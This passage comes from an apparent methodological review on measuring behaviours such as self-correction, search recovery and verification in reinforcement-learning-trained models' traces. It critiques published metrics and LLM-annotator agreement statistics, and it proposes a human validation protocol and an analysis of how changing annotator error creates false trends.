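The prompt doesn't quite match these descriptions. It allows verification by "code or text", so a trace with only one piece of code could count as cross validation. Under the prompt, progressive reasoning requires at least two pieces of code that solve different subproblems, and the code's result should not equal the final answer. But Xue and colleagues' printed example of progressive reasoning ends with code that returns 104, the final answer. Claude also looked for a fourth pattern, reasoning from special cases to a general conclusion, which the published comparison omits.

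The error correction label requires only a new code block after a buggy one. It doesn't require that a tool return exposed the bug or that the new code fixed it. The label would apply even if the model spotted the bug while rereading its code, or if its second attempt also crashed. Neither the main text nor the appendix compares Claude's labels with human ones.

Even if every label is right, the figures don't show which model is better at correcting errors, because the percentages include traces with no bug to correct. For example, SimpleTIR-32B would score 38.0% if it wrote buggy code in 50% of its traces and fixed it in 76% of those, while ReTool would score 25.8% if it wrote buggy code in 28% and fixed it in 92% of those. ReTool would then be better at correcting errors despite its lower score.

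Restricting the analysis to traces with right answers can also distort the repair rate and make models that repair the same share of bugs look different. Suppose a model repairs the code in 50 of 100 buggy traces, and 40 of the repaired traces and 5 of the others end in the right answer. Of the 45 traces that pass the filter, 40 contain a repair, or 89%, although the true repair rate is 50%. A second model might also repair 50 traces and get 40 of those right, but be better at finishing by hand when its code fails, so that 20 of its unrepaired traces end correctly. Its filtered repair rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%.

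Xue and colleagues attribute the greater variety in their model's reasoning to training it directly from a base model, whereas ReTool first learned from worked examples. That may be right, but the two models differ in other ways too. The comparison also doesn't show how either model changed during training. Measuring that would require labels from several checkpoints of the same model.

### Recovery from poor search results

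A search engine usually returns pages rather than an error message when a query is bad, so someone has to judge whether the pages help. To study how search agents handle evidence, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, a set of 190 expert-labeled agent traces, in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* They then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 more traces.

Their measure of recovery depends on an "evidence state". For each turn $t$ of trace $i$, the annotator judges whether the search results are clear ($C_{i,t}$) and sufficient ($Q_{i,t}$), scoring each 0 or 1:

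$$E_{i,t} = C_{i,t} + Q_{i,t}$$

A score of 0 means poor evidence, 1 partial and 2 good. A trace counts as recovered at the first turn where the evidence is good or the agent gives a correct answer. The main recovery measure is the share of all traces that have recovered by a given turn. ASearcher, the agent with the best answers overall, did best on this measure, and DeepResearcher did worst.

Under this definition of recovery, a trace whose first search returns good evidence counts as recovered immediately, even though it had nothing to recover from. Suppose one agent starts with good evidence in 70 of 100 traces and later finds it in 15 of the other 30, for a recovery score of 85%. Another agent starts with good evidence in 40 of 100 traces and later finds it in 40 of the other 60, for a score of 80%. The second agent gets the lower score even though it recovers from poor evidence more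 often (67% against 50%).

The evidence state also describes only the search results, not how the agent used them. Shao and colleagues discuss an agent that had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a page naming Jack Dee as the winner, then wrote that it still had to find out who won and searched again. By their definition, the agent had already recovered, although it had not yet used the evidence.

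The annotation prompts leave out some of the context needed to identify a response to feedback. GPT-4.1-mini judged the search results against the agent's latest query, without the original question, so an agent could get results rated "good" by searching for something easier. The prompt for query types defines a refined query as one based on new information, but it provides only the current and previous queries, so the annotator has to infer from them whether the search results prompted the change.

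A second analysis comes closer to measuring correction, because it follows traces that still lack good evidence. Refined and follow-up queries led to good evidence soonest, while repeated queries helped little. Some traces ended before the agent found good evidence, so Shao and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which estimates the share still without good evidence after $t$ turns as

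$$S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of traces still searching at turn $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that find good evidence on that turn. If 20 of 100 traces succeed on the first turn, 30 others then stop searching, and 10 of the remaining 50 succeed on the second, $S(2) = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The estimated recovery rate is 36%, compared with 30% if every stopped trace counts as a failure. The method assumes that the traces that stopped would have done as well as those that continued. That's doubtful here, since agents may stop on questions where further searching looks hopeless.

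### Locating the original error

An annotator must know where an error is to decide whether a change addresses it. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a useful rule for locating errors. They collected 1,243 failed traces from search agents and marked the earliest decision that established each failure. When misleading evidence first appeared in a tool return, they marked the agent's error rather than the return. This was the call that produced the return if the call was wrong, and otherwise the first step where the agent misread or misused the return.

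An agent asked about the 1994 World Cup might search for the 1998 one, in which case the error is the query. If it searches for the right year but copies the wrong figure from a page covering both tournaments, the error is the copying. That page can't have prompted a correction, because the agent received it before making the error. For tool feedback to have caused a correction, a later tool result must have shown that the figure was wrong.

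Liang and colleagues discarded traces where the environment caused the failure, such as those where the search engine never returned any results. A training study should also separate these traces from the rest. If a search service is unreliable in the first week of training and stable in the second, retries will become less common even if the policy doesn't change.

In a quarter of the failed traces, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text, usually by the time of the critical error. After that error, agents made 16.7 more tool calls on average without repairing it. The dataset contains only failures, so it excludes traces where an agent made a similar error, recovered and answered correctly. These figures therefore don't show that search agents rarely correct themselves.

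Finding the critical error is also hard to automate. The best system, using GPT-5.5, chose the same step as the human annotator in 44.9% of traces, and a step within the annotator's acceptable range in 58.7%. Only one person labeled each trace, so it isn't clear how often two people would have agreed. In a training study, labeling is easier if the annotator model looks for specific errors that a tool exposed rather than the single cause of a failure.

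### Counting corrections against opportunities

An opportunity is an error that a tool return has exposed, whether or not the policy responds. The correction rate is the number of corrected errors divided by the number of opportunities.

Suppose an early checkpoint makes 400 errors that tools expose and corrects 200 of them, while a late checkpoint makes 100 such errors on the same questions and corrects 80. The number of corrections falls by 60%, but the correction rate rises from 50% to 80%. Reporting that self-correction became less common would accurately describe the traces but mislead readers about how the policy responds to errors.

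The higher rate may not mean that the policy got better at correcting any kind of error. The early checkpoint's 400 errors might consist of 100 simple ones, such as undefined variables, and 300 hard ones. If it corrects 80% of the simple errors and 40% of the hard ones, it corrects 80 + 120 = 200 errors. If the late checkpoint makes only simple errors and still corrects 80% of them, it corrects 80 out of 100. These figures match both totals without any change in how well the policy corrects either kind of error. Reporting rates by type of error would reveal this.

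Opportunities for correction can also become more common during training. *ToRL*'s policy wrote code in 40% of its responses at first and in 80% after 100 steps. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on the Countdown game raised the average number of executable tool calls from below one per trace to about one. A policy that makes more calls has more chances to make an error that a tool can expose, although it will make fewer such errors if its code improves. The reward can also affect how many errors there are to correct. In one experiment, *ToRL* penalized code that wouldn't run, and its developers suspected that this encouraged overly simple code. Such a policy might correct fewer errors because its simpler code contains fewer of them.

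Several counting rules can change the result:

- **Repeated failures.** If the policy needs five attempts to fix one bug, the log contains several error messages but only one correction. Grouping all the messages about one bug into a single opportunity avoids making a persistent policy look worse than one that gives up.
- **Limits on tool calls.** An error exposed by the last permitted call leaves no chance to run a repair. Xue and colleagues allowed more turns later in training, which by itself could increase the number of confirmed repairs. A team can use the same limit for every checkpoint when it collects traces for annotation, and report opportunities on the last call separately.
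- **Missed opportunities.** An annotator asked only for corrections won't list the errors that the policy ignored. The prompt should first ask for every return that exposes an error, and then ask what the policy did about each one.

The last rule is the hardest to apply because ordinary outputs can expose errors too. If the policy in the worked trace had received 401 from the tool and still answered 467, no exception would have marked the missed correction, so the annotator would have to notice that the answer contradicted the output.

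### Revisions that would have happened anyway

Some policies often revise their code even after it works, so their revision rate after errors can overstate their response to feedback. If a policy revises after 75% of error returns and 20% of clean returns, the 20% is its background rate, and the difference of 55 percentage points is the better measure of its response.

The same comparison is needed when measuring trends over training. If revisions after errors rise from 75% to 90% while revisions after clean returns rise from 20% to 50%, the difference shrinks from 55 points to 40. The policy revises more often in both cases, but errors make less difference to whether it revises than they did before.

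The background rate is only a rough guide. Clean returns may come from easier questions, where the policy has less reason to revise. Some clean returns also expose errors, as 401 did, so revisions after them are responses to feedback and shouldn't count toward the background rate. Computing the rate only from clean returns that agree with what the policy had written makes the comparison fairer, but an annotator has to identify those returns.

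Replaying traces gives stronger evidence. Researchers keep a trace up to the tool return, replace the return, and let the model continue from there several times. In the worked trace, they could replace 401 with 467, the value the model expected. If the model usually corrects its formula after 401 and rarely after 467, the return caused the correction. If it corrects the formula equally often after both, it probably would have found the error without the tool.

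Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with advice instead of tool output. They took 213 failed runs by the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, resumed each one from the step their system had identified as the critical error, and added a message. Advice specific to the error led to a right answer in 17.4% of runs, compared with 5.6% for a general request to reconsider, so the content of the message made a difference. Starting again from the original question without advice fixed 9.4%, so some failures needed only another attempt.

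Replays require a saved copy of the policy and working tools, since the policy may make new calls after the replaced output. Replaying every trace would take too much compute, but a team could replay a random sample of the labeled corrections from an early and a late checkpoint. If the tool's output caused the correction in most of the early sample but only half of the late one, the rate of tool-driven correction would have risen less than the labeled rate.

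## Measuring agreement with human annotators

Researchers can confirm from a log that a policy ran a test or changed its code, but many behavior labels depend entirely on how someone reads the text. To check an annotator model's reading, researchers have people label some of the same traces and compare the two sets of labels. They usually summarize the comparison in one number, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common the behavior was and exactly what the people did.

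### When 90% agreement is good and when it isn't

Suppose a person and an annotator model each decide whether 100 traces contain verification, and they agree on 90 of them. The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = hm + (1-h)(1-m)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the human and the model agree, $h$ is the share the human labels "yes", and $m$ is the share the model labels "yes". The expected agreement $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach if they kept those shares but assigned their "yes" labels to traces at random.

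| | Behavior in half the traces | Behavior in a tenth of the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Only the human says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the model says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity, taking the human as correct | 90% | 50% |

In the last column, a model that never found verification would also agree with the person on 90 traces, but its kappa would be 0. The kappa of 0.44 shows the problem better than the 90% agreement does, since the model found only half the traces the person marked.

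*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with real labels. It used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label behaviors, such as making assumptions about a social group, in reasoning that leads models to stereotyped answers. On 100 traces that people had also labeled, three of the labels matched the human ones 84% of the time, but their kappas were 0.65, 0.64 and 0.46. A label called "unresolved" matched in 77% of traces and had a kappa of only 0.07.

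Kappa can also change with how common a behavior is, even if the annotator stays equally accurate. An annotator with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the traces contain the behavior, 0.59 if a tenth do and 0.24 if one in fifty does. A kappa measured on one set of traces therefore may not apply to another. Ramineni and colleagues weighted their sample so that about 80% of it would come from wrong answers, although the policies they sampled answered more than 90% of questions correctly. Behaviors that accompany errors were probably much more common in this sample than in the 250,976 traces the team later labeled. Publishing the four counts behind each kappa, as in the top of the table above, would let readers calculate sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on prevalence in this way.

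### One figure for several labels

A study with several labels can calculate a kappa for each one or pool all the yes/no decisions into one calculation. Pooling can hide chance-level agreement. Suppose a person and a model both report forward reasoning in 90% of traces and backtracking in 10%, but each picks those traces at random. They agree on 82% of traces for each label, which is the rate expected by chance, so both kappas are 0. With the labels pooled, each annotator says yes half the time, so expected agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The pooled kappa is higher only because both annotators report forward reasoning much more often than backtracking.

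In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the Act-ONOMY taxonomy to label 947,383 steps taken by AI agents. They compared the model's labels with one person's on 56 steps and found a pooled kappa of 0.30. Of the nine action groups in the sample, only retrieval had a higher kappa, at 0.43. Kappa was 0.11 for grounding and −0.16 for evaluating.

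In the published counts, the person labeled 7 steps as evaluating and the model labeled 9. With these counts, the kappa of −0.16 is possible only if the two never gave that label to the same step. They still agreed on 71% of steps because both left most steps without that label.

The planning label, with a kappa of 0.22, matters more for the paper's conclusions. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. Zhao and colleagues kept the share of planning labels as a feature describing an agent's character, partly because it was very stable across runs of the same model on the same kind of task, with a reliability of 0.96. But a model that consistently overuses a label would also produce a stable feature, so high reliability doesn't rule out that error.

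*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.816 for a scheme of eight reasoning actions in coding traces. This is good evidence that the labels work overall, but frequent actions such as writing code can dominate that figure, so a team interested in verification would need the kappa for the verification label.

### Comparing quoted passages

Kappa requires a fixed list of items because its calculation includes the cases where both annotators say no. If annotators can quote any passages they choose, the passages they both left unmarked can't be counted.

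One way to measure agreement is to compare the sets of labels that a person and a model give each step or turn. If the person labels a step "planning" and "executing" and the model labels it "planning" and "reasoning", they share one of three distinct labels, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the index averaged 0.36 for the ten action groups and 0.27 for the finer subactions.

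Another is to match individual quotes and calculate an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{human quotes} + \text{model quotes}}$$

The agreement score depends on what counts as a match. In the worked trace about multiples of 3 and 5, a person might quote "let me check this another way" while the model quotes the line of code that follows. Both quotes refer to the same check but share no words. Suppose a person quotes 10 checks and the model quotes 12, with 8 pairs in the same turn but only 5 pairs that overlap by at least half their words. The F1 score is 0.73 if quotes only have to be in the same turn and 0.45 if they have to overlap by at least half. Matching by turn is enough for a study that reports how many turns contain a check, but the overlap rule is more relevant if the study reports the length of checks.

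Zhao and colleagues' annotator had to find and name the behaviors, whereas Gao and colleagues tested Act-ONOMY on preselected passages. This could explain part of the gap between Gao and colleagues' kappas of 0.66–0.79 and Zhao and colleagues' 0.30, though the annotator models and traces also differed.

### What people can agree on

A model's agreement with human annotators means little unless we also know how well humans agree with each other on the same task. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to label whether attempts at math problems, many of them unsolvable, treated the problem as solvable. On 100 traces, kappa was 0.94 between the model and each of two people, and 0.96 between the two people, so a better annotator model could hardly improve on this result. The task is also unusually easy, because each trace needs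 only one label and the policy's conclusion is often explicit.

A model can exceed the agreement between human annotators, often called a ceiling, without being better at labeling than they are. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, three people labeled each of 84 spans of reasoning. Their agreement was 0.666 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.715 with the majority label, matching it in 64 of the 84 spans.

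A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so a labeler will tend to agree with it more often than with a single person. Suppose three people and a model each give the right yes/no label 85% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and see the behavior in half the traces. Any given pair of people will agree on about 75% of traces (kappa 0.49), while the model will agree with the majority of the three on about 81% (kappa 0.61). The model's kappa is higher even though all four are equally accurate.

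If human annotators agree poorly on a label, the team should revise its definition before trying another annotator model. If two people who have read the same codebook can't apply the label consistently, the model has no clear standard to meet.

### How many traces to label

An approximate standard error for kappa is

$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independently sampled items. For the two columns of the first table, this gives 95% intervals of about 0.68–0.92 and 0.12–0.77. The second is too wide to be much use. By the same formula, narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 140 traces if half contain the behavior, but more than 1,000 if a tenth do. The 56 steps in Zhao and colleagues' check give intervals of about −0.17 to 0.39 for grounding and 0.06 to 0.79 for retrieval, so it isn't even clear which label is more reliable.

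Labeling many sentences from a few traces gives a less precise estimate of agreement than labeling the same number from many traces, because someone who misunderstands a trace may mislabel many of its sentences. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models infer teenagers' mental health from their private messages. Two people independently coded 6,658 sentences of the models' reasoning and reached a kappa of 0.865 for each sentence's main function. The sentences came from only 40 traces, or about 166 per trace. If the errors within a trace had a correlation of just 0.05, the sample would give about as much precision as 720 independent sentences. Resampling whole traces, rather than sentences, gives a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation.

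For rare behaviors, the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends mostly on the number of positive cases. If a person finds the behavior in 10 traces and the model catches 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 24% to 76%. If the model catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. If 10% of traces contain the behavior, a random sample would need around 1,000 traces to include 100 positive cases.

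Sampling separately from the traces that the model labeled yes and no reduces the annotation needed, but the results then need weighting. Suppose the model finds verification in 1,000 of 10,000 traces. People read 150 of those and confirm 135, then read 150 of the others and find 3 that the model missed. Within this sample, the model caught 135 of 138 cases, or 98%. But 3 misses in 150 traces is 2%, which scales to about 180 of the 9,000 traces labeled no, while the confirmed labels scale to about 900 of the 1,000 labeled yes. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 900 out of 1,080, or 83%. This estimate is less certain than a sample of 300 traces might lead readers to expect, because it depends heavily on those 3 misses.

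### What studies report

The table below shows a selection of published checks. It includes one more study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps of AI agents doing scientific tasks and to link related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it addressed.

| Study | Annotator model | Sample | Unit | Result |
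|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiros and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 100 traces | Whole trace, one label | Kappa 0.94 with each of two people; 0.96 between them |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 164 traces | Sentence | Kappa 0.91 with a person's corrections of its own labels |
| Yin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | A random sample of coding traces | Span, eight labels | Kappa 0.816 |
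| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | GPT-5 | 84 spans | Span, eight labels | Kappa 0.715 with the majority; Fleiss' kappa 0.666 among people |
| Ramineni and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 traces | Whole trace, eight yes/no labels | Kappas from 0.07 to 0.84; dropped two labels below 0.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 56 steps from 8 traces | Step, ten yes/no labels | Kappas from −0.16 to 0.43; pooled 0.30 |
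| Ríos-García and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 traces | Labeled steps and links | 95.7% human–model agreement; 92.6% human–human |

The tasks differ too much across rows to support a ranking of the annotator models. For example, deciding whether a model gives up on a problem in a trace is easier than finding every instance of planning in an agent's run.

None of these checks tests labels at different points in a training run. Some of the studies behind claims about training, including those by Gandhi and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Pardinas and colleagues, report no human check, so readers can't tell how accurate their labels are.

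### Checks that show less than they seem to

The kappa of 0.91 in the table comes from a person who reviewed all of GPT-5.6 Sol's proposed labels and changed only those that seemed wrong. This is higher than the 0.865 between two people working independently, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol applies the codebook better than a second person would. Ding and colleagues seem aware of this, since they call their figure "workflow concordance" rather than reliability. They could have tested the model directly by having it label the 40 traces that people had already coded, excluding any that supplied examples for its prompt.

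The figures from Ríos-García and colleagues have a similar problem. Their three experts reviewed labels that Claude had already assigned and nearly always called them correct. The team concludes that the model agrees with people more often (95.7%) than people agree with each other (92.6%). But two reviewers who each rejected a random 4.3% of the labels would agree with each other about 92% of the time. The agreement between the experts is close to that chance level, with a kappa of 0.067. For example, one reviewer rejected 39 of the step labels and another rejected 4, and their published agreement rate implies that they rejected none of the same labels.

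Ríos-García and colleagues argue that kappa is misleadingly low here because nearly all the labels are correct, and they prefer an adjusted version called PABAK, which is 0.853. They are right that such lopsided labels distort kappa. But with two categories, PABAK only rescales raw agreement, $p_o$, to $2p_o - 1$, so it can't show whether the reviewers agree about which labels are wrong.

Reviewing existing labels also can't reveal missing ones, and missing labels could inflate the paper's finding that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. The method counts a piece of evidence as ignored if Claude drew no link from it to a later step, even if Claude simply missed the link. An expert would have to draw the links independently to find out how often Claude missed one.

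**Testing on the traces used for tuning.** When a team revises its definitions until the labels match, the agreement shows only that the definitions fit those traces. Two members of Ramineni's team labeled 12 pilot traces before their main test. Their kappa for one label, reflecting on the question's purpose, rose from 0 to 1 on the same 12 traces after they refined the instructions. Some of that improvement may be real, but the annotators had already seen the cases and knew where they had disagreed. Gao and colleagues used a better test: after revising their rules, they measured agreement again on new sentences.

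Choosing an annotator model or a prompt can cause the same problem. Ramineni and colleagues used 21 traces to compare models and prompts and reserved others for testing, but their published kappas cover the full labeled set, including the traces used for the comparison. Dropping unreliable labels after seeing the results is also a form of selection. Ramineni and colleagues dropped a label with a kappa of 0.18 and kept one with 0.30, although with 100 traces the confidence intervals for the two overlap substantially. Dropping weak labels is still better than drawing conclusions from them, but the remaining labels need another test on new traces.

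Both human annotators in the studies by Xiros and colleagues and Ramineni and colleagues were also authors, as were three of the seven annotators in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. Authors know the material well, which helps with difficult traces. But they may share assumptions that are missing from the codebook, so their agreement can't show whether anyone else could apply it. If they know which result would support the paper, they may also unconsciously favor it in borderline cases. Hiding the source of each trace reduces this risk. Having even one outsider label the same traces from the written codebook would test whether the definitions are clear enough.

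### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a more direct way to decide whether a model can take a person's place, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people to label the same items and works like this:

1. Set aside one person's labels. For each trace, compare that person's label and the model's label with those of the remaining people.
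2. Give the model a point if it matches the others at least as well as the person does. Give the person a point if they match at least as well as the model. A tie gives both a point.
3. Test whether the model's share of points, $\rho_{\text{model}}$, is greater than $\rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much the team saves by using a model, so it is larger when the people are expensive experts.
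4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 traces, the model and Anna match the other two people equally well 86 times, the model does better 5 times, and Anna does better 9 times. The model then does at least as well as Anna on 91% of traces, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 95%. With an allowance of 0.15, the model's share must be convincingly above 80%, and it is. The test applies the same standard to both, which avoids the unfair advantage a model gets when researchers compare it with a majority vote.

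A useless model can pass the test when the behavior is rare and the team uses simple matching on a random sample. If three people agree perfectly that 10 of 100 traces contain backtracking, a model that always answers no ties with each person on 90 traces and loses on 10. That means the model does at least as well as each person on 90% of traces, and each person does at least as well as the model on 100%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model passes. If half the traces contained backtracking, it would tie on only 50 and fail clearly. A team should therefore include plenty of positive cases and report sensitivity alongside the result.

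The test also doesn't show whether the human annotators are consistent. If they apply a vague label inconsistently, a model that is just as inconsistent can pass. Low human–human kappas would reveal this problem.

### A validation protocol

This procedure is for a study that claims a behavior became more or less common during training. The numbers are for traces that take about ten minutes to read.

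1. **Finish the codebook first.** Develop the definitions, prompt and counting rules on a separate set of traces, and choose the annotator model there too. Then fix all of them, along with the level of accuracy the claim requires. A claimed rise of 5 points needs much better labels than a rise of 40.

2. **Draw new test traces from the whole training run.** For example, take 100 each from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, all answering the same questions. For a rare behavior, sample separately from the traces that the model labeled yes and no, and record what share of each group the sample includes. If the "no" group is much larger, read more of it, because each missed case there carries a large weight.

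3. **Recruit three people, including at least one who didn't help write the codebook.** Train them on the development traces. During the test, hide the model's labels, the checkpoint and the correctness of the final answer, and mix the checkpoints together.

4. **Have them label independently, in the unit that the study reports.** If the study reports checks per trace, they should find and count the checks rather than approve a list. Save these labels before any discussion. Three people reading 300 traces need about 150 hours. If that is too much, one person can read all 300 while the other two read the same 100, which takes about 83 hours.

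5. **Compare the labels for each behavior separately.** Publish the four yes/no counts, sensitivity, specificity, and both human–model and human–human kappas. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole traces, and give the figures for each checkpoint as well as the total. For quoted passages, state the matching rule.

6. **Run the alternative annotator test on the traces that all three people labeled.** Choose the allowance before looking at the results, and check that a model that always says no would fail.

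7. **Read the disagreements.** Some will be mistakes by the model, some will be mistakes by people, and others will come from gaps in the codebook. If the team changes the codebook, prompt or annotator model as a result, these traces become development material, and the next test needs new ones.

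## How annotator error that changes during training creates false trends

Suppose a share $p$ of a checkpoint's traces contain a behavior. An annotator with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ correctly labels a share $p \times Se$ of all the traces, and wrongly labels a share $(1-p)(1-Sp)$. The rate that a study reports is the sum of the two:

$$\text{observed rate} = p \times Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

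*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows this with real annotators. Three small open models labeled 500 tweets, 43% of which were hate speech according to the dataset's human labels. Mistral missed 5.1% of the hateful tweets and flagged 60.4% of the others. The equation gives 0.43 × 0.949 + 0.57 × 0.604 = 75.2%, which matches the rate published for Mistral. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors canceled out, so its total was 43.0%, the same as the human rate.

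### A rise without a change in behavior

Now keep the true rate at 20% throughout training and change only the annotator's accuracy. With 1,000 traces from each checkpoint, the counts look like this:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with the behavior | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Correctly labeled | 120 | 180 |
| Wrongly labeled | 40 | 120 |
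| Observed rate | 16% | 30% |

A plot of these rates would show the behavior nearly doubling, although the policy does it as often as before. The higher sensitivity adds 6 points to the measured rate and the lower specificity adds 8, though specificity changed only a third as much. Most traces lack the behavior, so a small increase in the false alarm rate adds many false positives. An update to the annotator model between the early and late labeling could have the same effect.

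Measuring agreement at both checkpoints might not reveal the problem. Compared with a perfect reader, this annotator is right on 88% of the early traces and 86% of the late ones, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.63. But its early errors are mostly misses, which lower the measured rate, and its late errors are mostly false alarms, which raise it. Both kinds of error reduce agreement by similar amounts, so a team needs sensitivity and specificity for each checkpoint as well as kappa.

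A change in annotator error can also hide a real trend. If the true rate rises from 20% to 30% while sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and specificity stays at 0.95, the observed rate goes from 22% to 21.5%.

Constant error does less damage. If sensitivity and specificity are the same at both checkpoints, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$\text{observed change} = (Se + Sp - 1) \times \text{true change}$$

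With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true rise from 20% to 40% is measured as a rise from 24% to 38%. The measured trend is smaller than the true one but has the same direction, as long as the annotator does better than chance.

Even then, a total that is correct at one checkpoint can be wrong at others. If Zephyr's error rates stayed constant, a true rise from 20% to 43% would appear as a rise from 33% to 43%. A team that checked only the late total would find it correct and have no reason to suspect that the early figure was 13 points too high.

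### The condition for a fair comparison

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, state a general condition for studies that use a model's labels in place of human ones. If $Y$ is the right label, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's label and $X$ stands for the variables under study, the error $e = \hat{Y} - Y$ has to satisfy

$$E[e \mid X] = 0$$

The errors must average zero within every group the study compares, which in a training study means at every checkpoint. In the table above, the average error is −4 points at the early checkpoint and +10 at the late one.

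If a study reports only the difference between two checkpoints, an average error that is the same at both cancels out. But constant sensitivity and specificity don't ensure that the average error stays the same. When the true rate rises, there are more cases to miss and fewer chances for false alarms, so the average error changes and the measured trend is smaller than the true one.

Yang and Wang illustrate the condition with 10,000 simulated patients, some of whom take a drug that raises the risk of a side effect. The drug's true effect is to increase the log-odds of the side effect by 1.0.

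| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two annotators with higher accuracy give worse estimates than the one that makes random mistakes. If the treated patients were late traces and the rest were early ones, the annotator in the last row would miss 30% of early cases and 3% of late ones. It would overstate the trend by 43%, even though about 94% of its labels would be correct.

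Their reanalysis of a literacy trial shows a similar problem with real labels. Human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model that came closest to the human estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, though the highest correlation among the models was 0.73. In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television news, the choice of model could reverse the finding. Choosing an annotator by its overall agreement with people therefore doesn't ensure that it will measure a difference well.

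### Why the error would move with training

Reinforcement learning changes how a policy writes, and an annotator reads only what the policy writes. The table lists some changes that could plausibly affect the annotator's accuracy. These are reasons to expect differential error, not measurements of it.

| Change in the traces | Likely effect on the annotator | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
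| The policy describes its checks more clearly | Misses fewer of them | Rises |
| A stock phrase such as "let me double-check" spreads, often with no check after it | Raises more false alarms | Rises |
| Garbled text, common early on, disappears | Misses fewer cases than before | Rises |
| More answers are right | Dismisses fewer checks as useless | Rises |
| The policy starts to mix languages | Misses cases unlike the examples in its prompt | Falls |

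Most of these changes raise the measured rate, and most claims about training also report an increase. Leaving the right answer out of the annotator's prompt only partly removes the effect of the trained model's accuracy on the labels, because a capable annotator can often solve the problem itself. Longer traces can also change the error rate because they contain more passages to mislabel.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that one set of labels can suit some traces better than others. Two people labeled 34 traces from each of two Qwen3 models with the same base architecture, one trained to reason at length and one not. They recorded whether each trace relied on formal logic, everyday interpretation, both, or neither clearly. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 on the reasoning model's traces and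 0.15 on the other model's.

The team then rebuilt the labels from simpler yes/no judgments, such as whether the trace contained explicit logical language. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other model. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the reasoning model's traces contain more explicit signals, while the other model's are more ambiguous.

Chance could explain much of that gap because the samples are small, and kappa also depends on how common each label is. The labels describe a style of reasoning rather than verification or backtracking, and the comparison is between two finished models, not two checkpoints. Still, if training makes a policy's writing more explicit in the same way, even human annotators would label its late traces more consistently than its early ones.

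### A million traces and no reported rise

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether models change their minds partway through a trace more often, and more usefully, as reinforcement learning continues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

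They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and used 20 from each run of the small model and 10 from each run of the larger ones. Every checkpoint attempted the same problems eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. This produced 1,043,200 traces.

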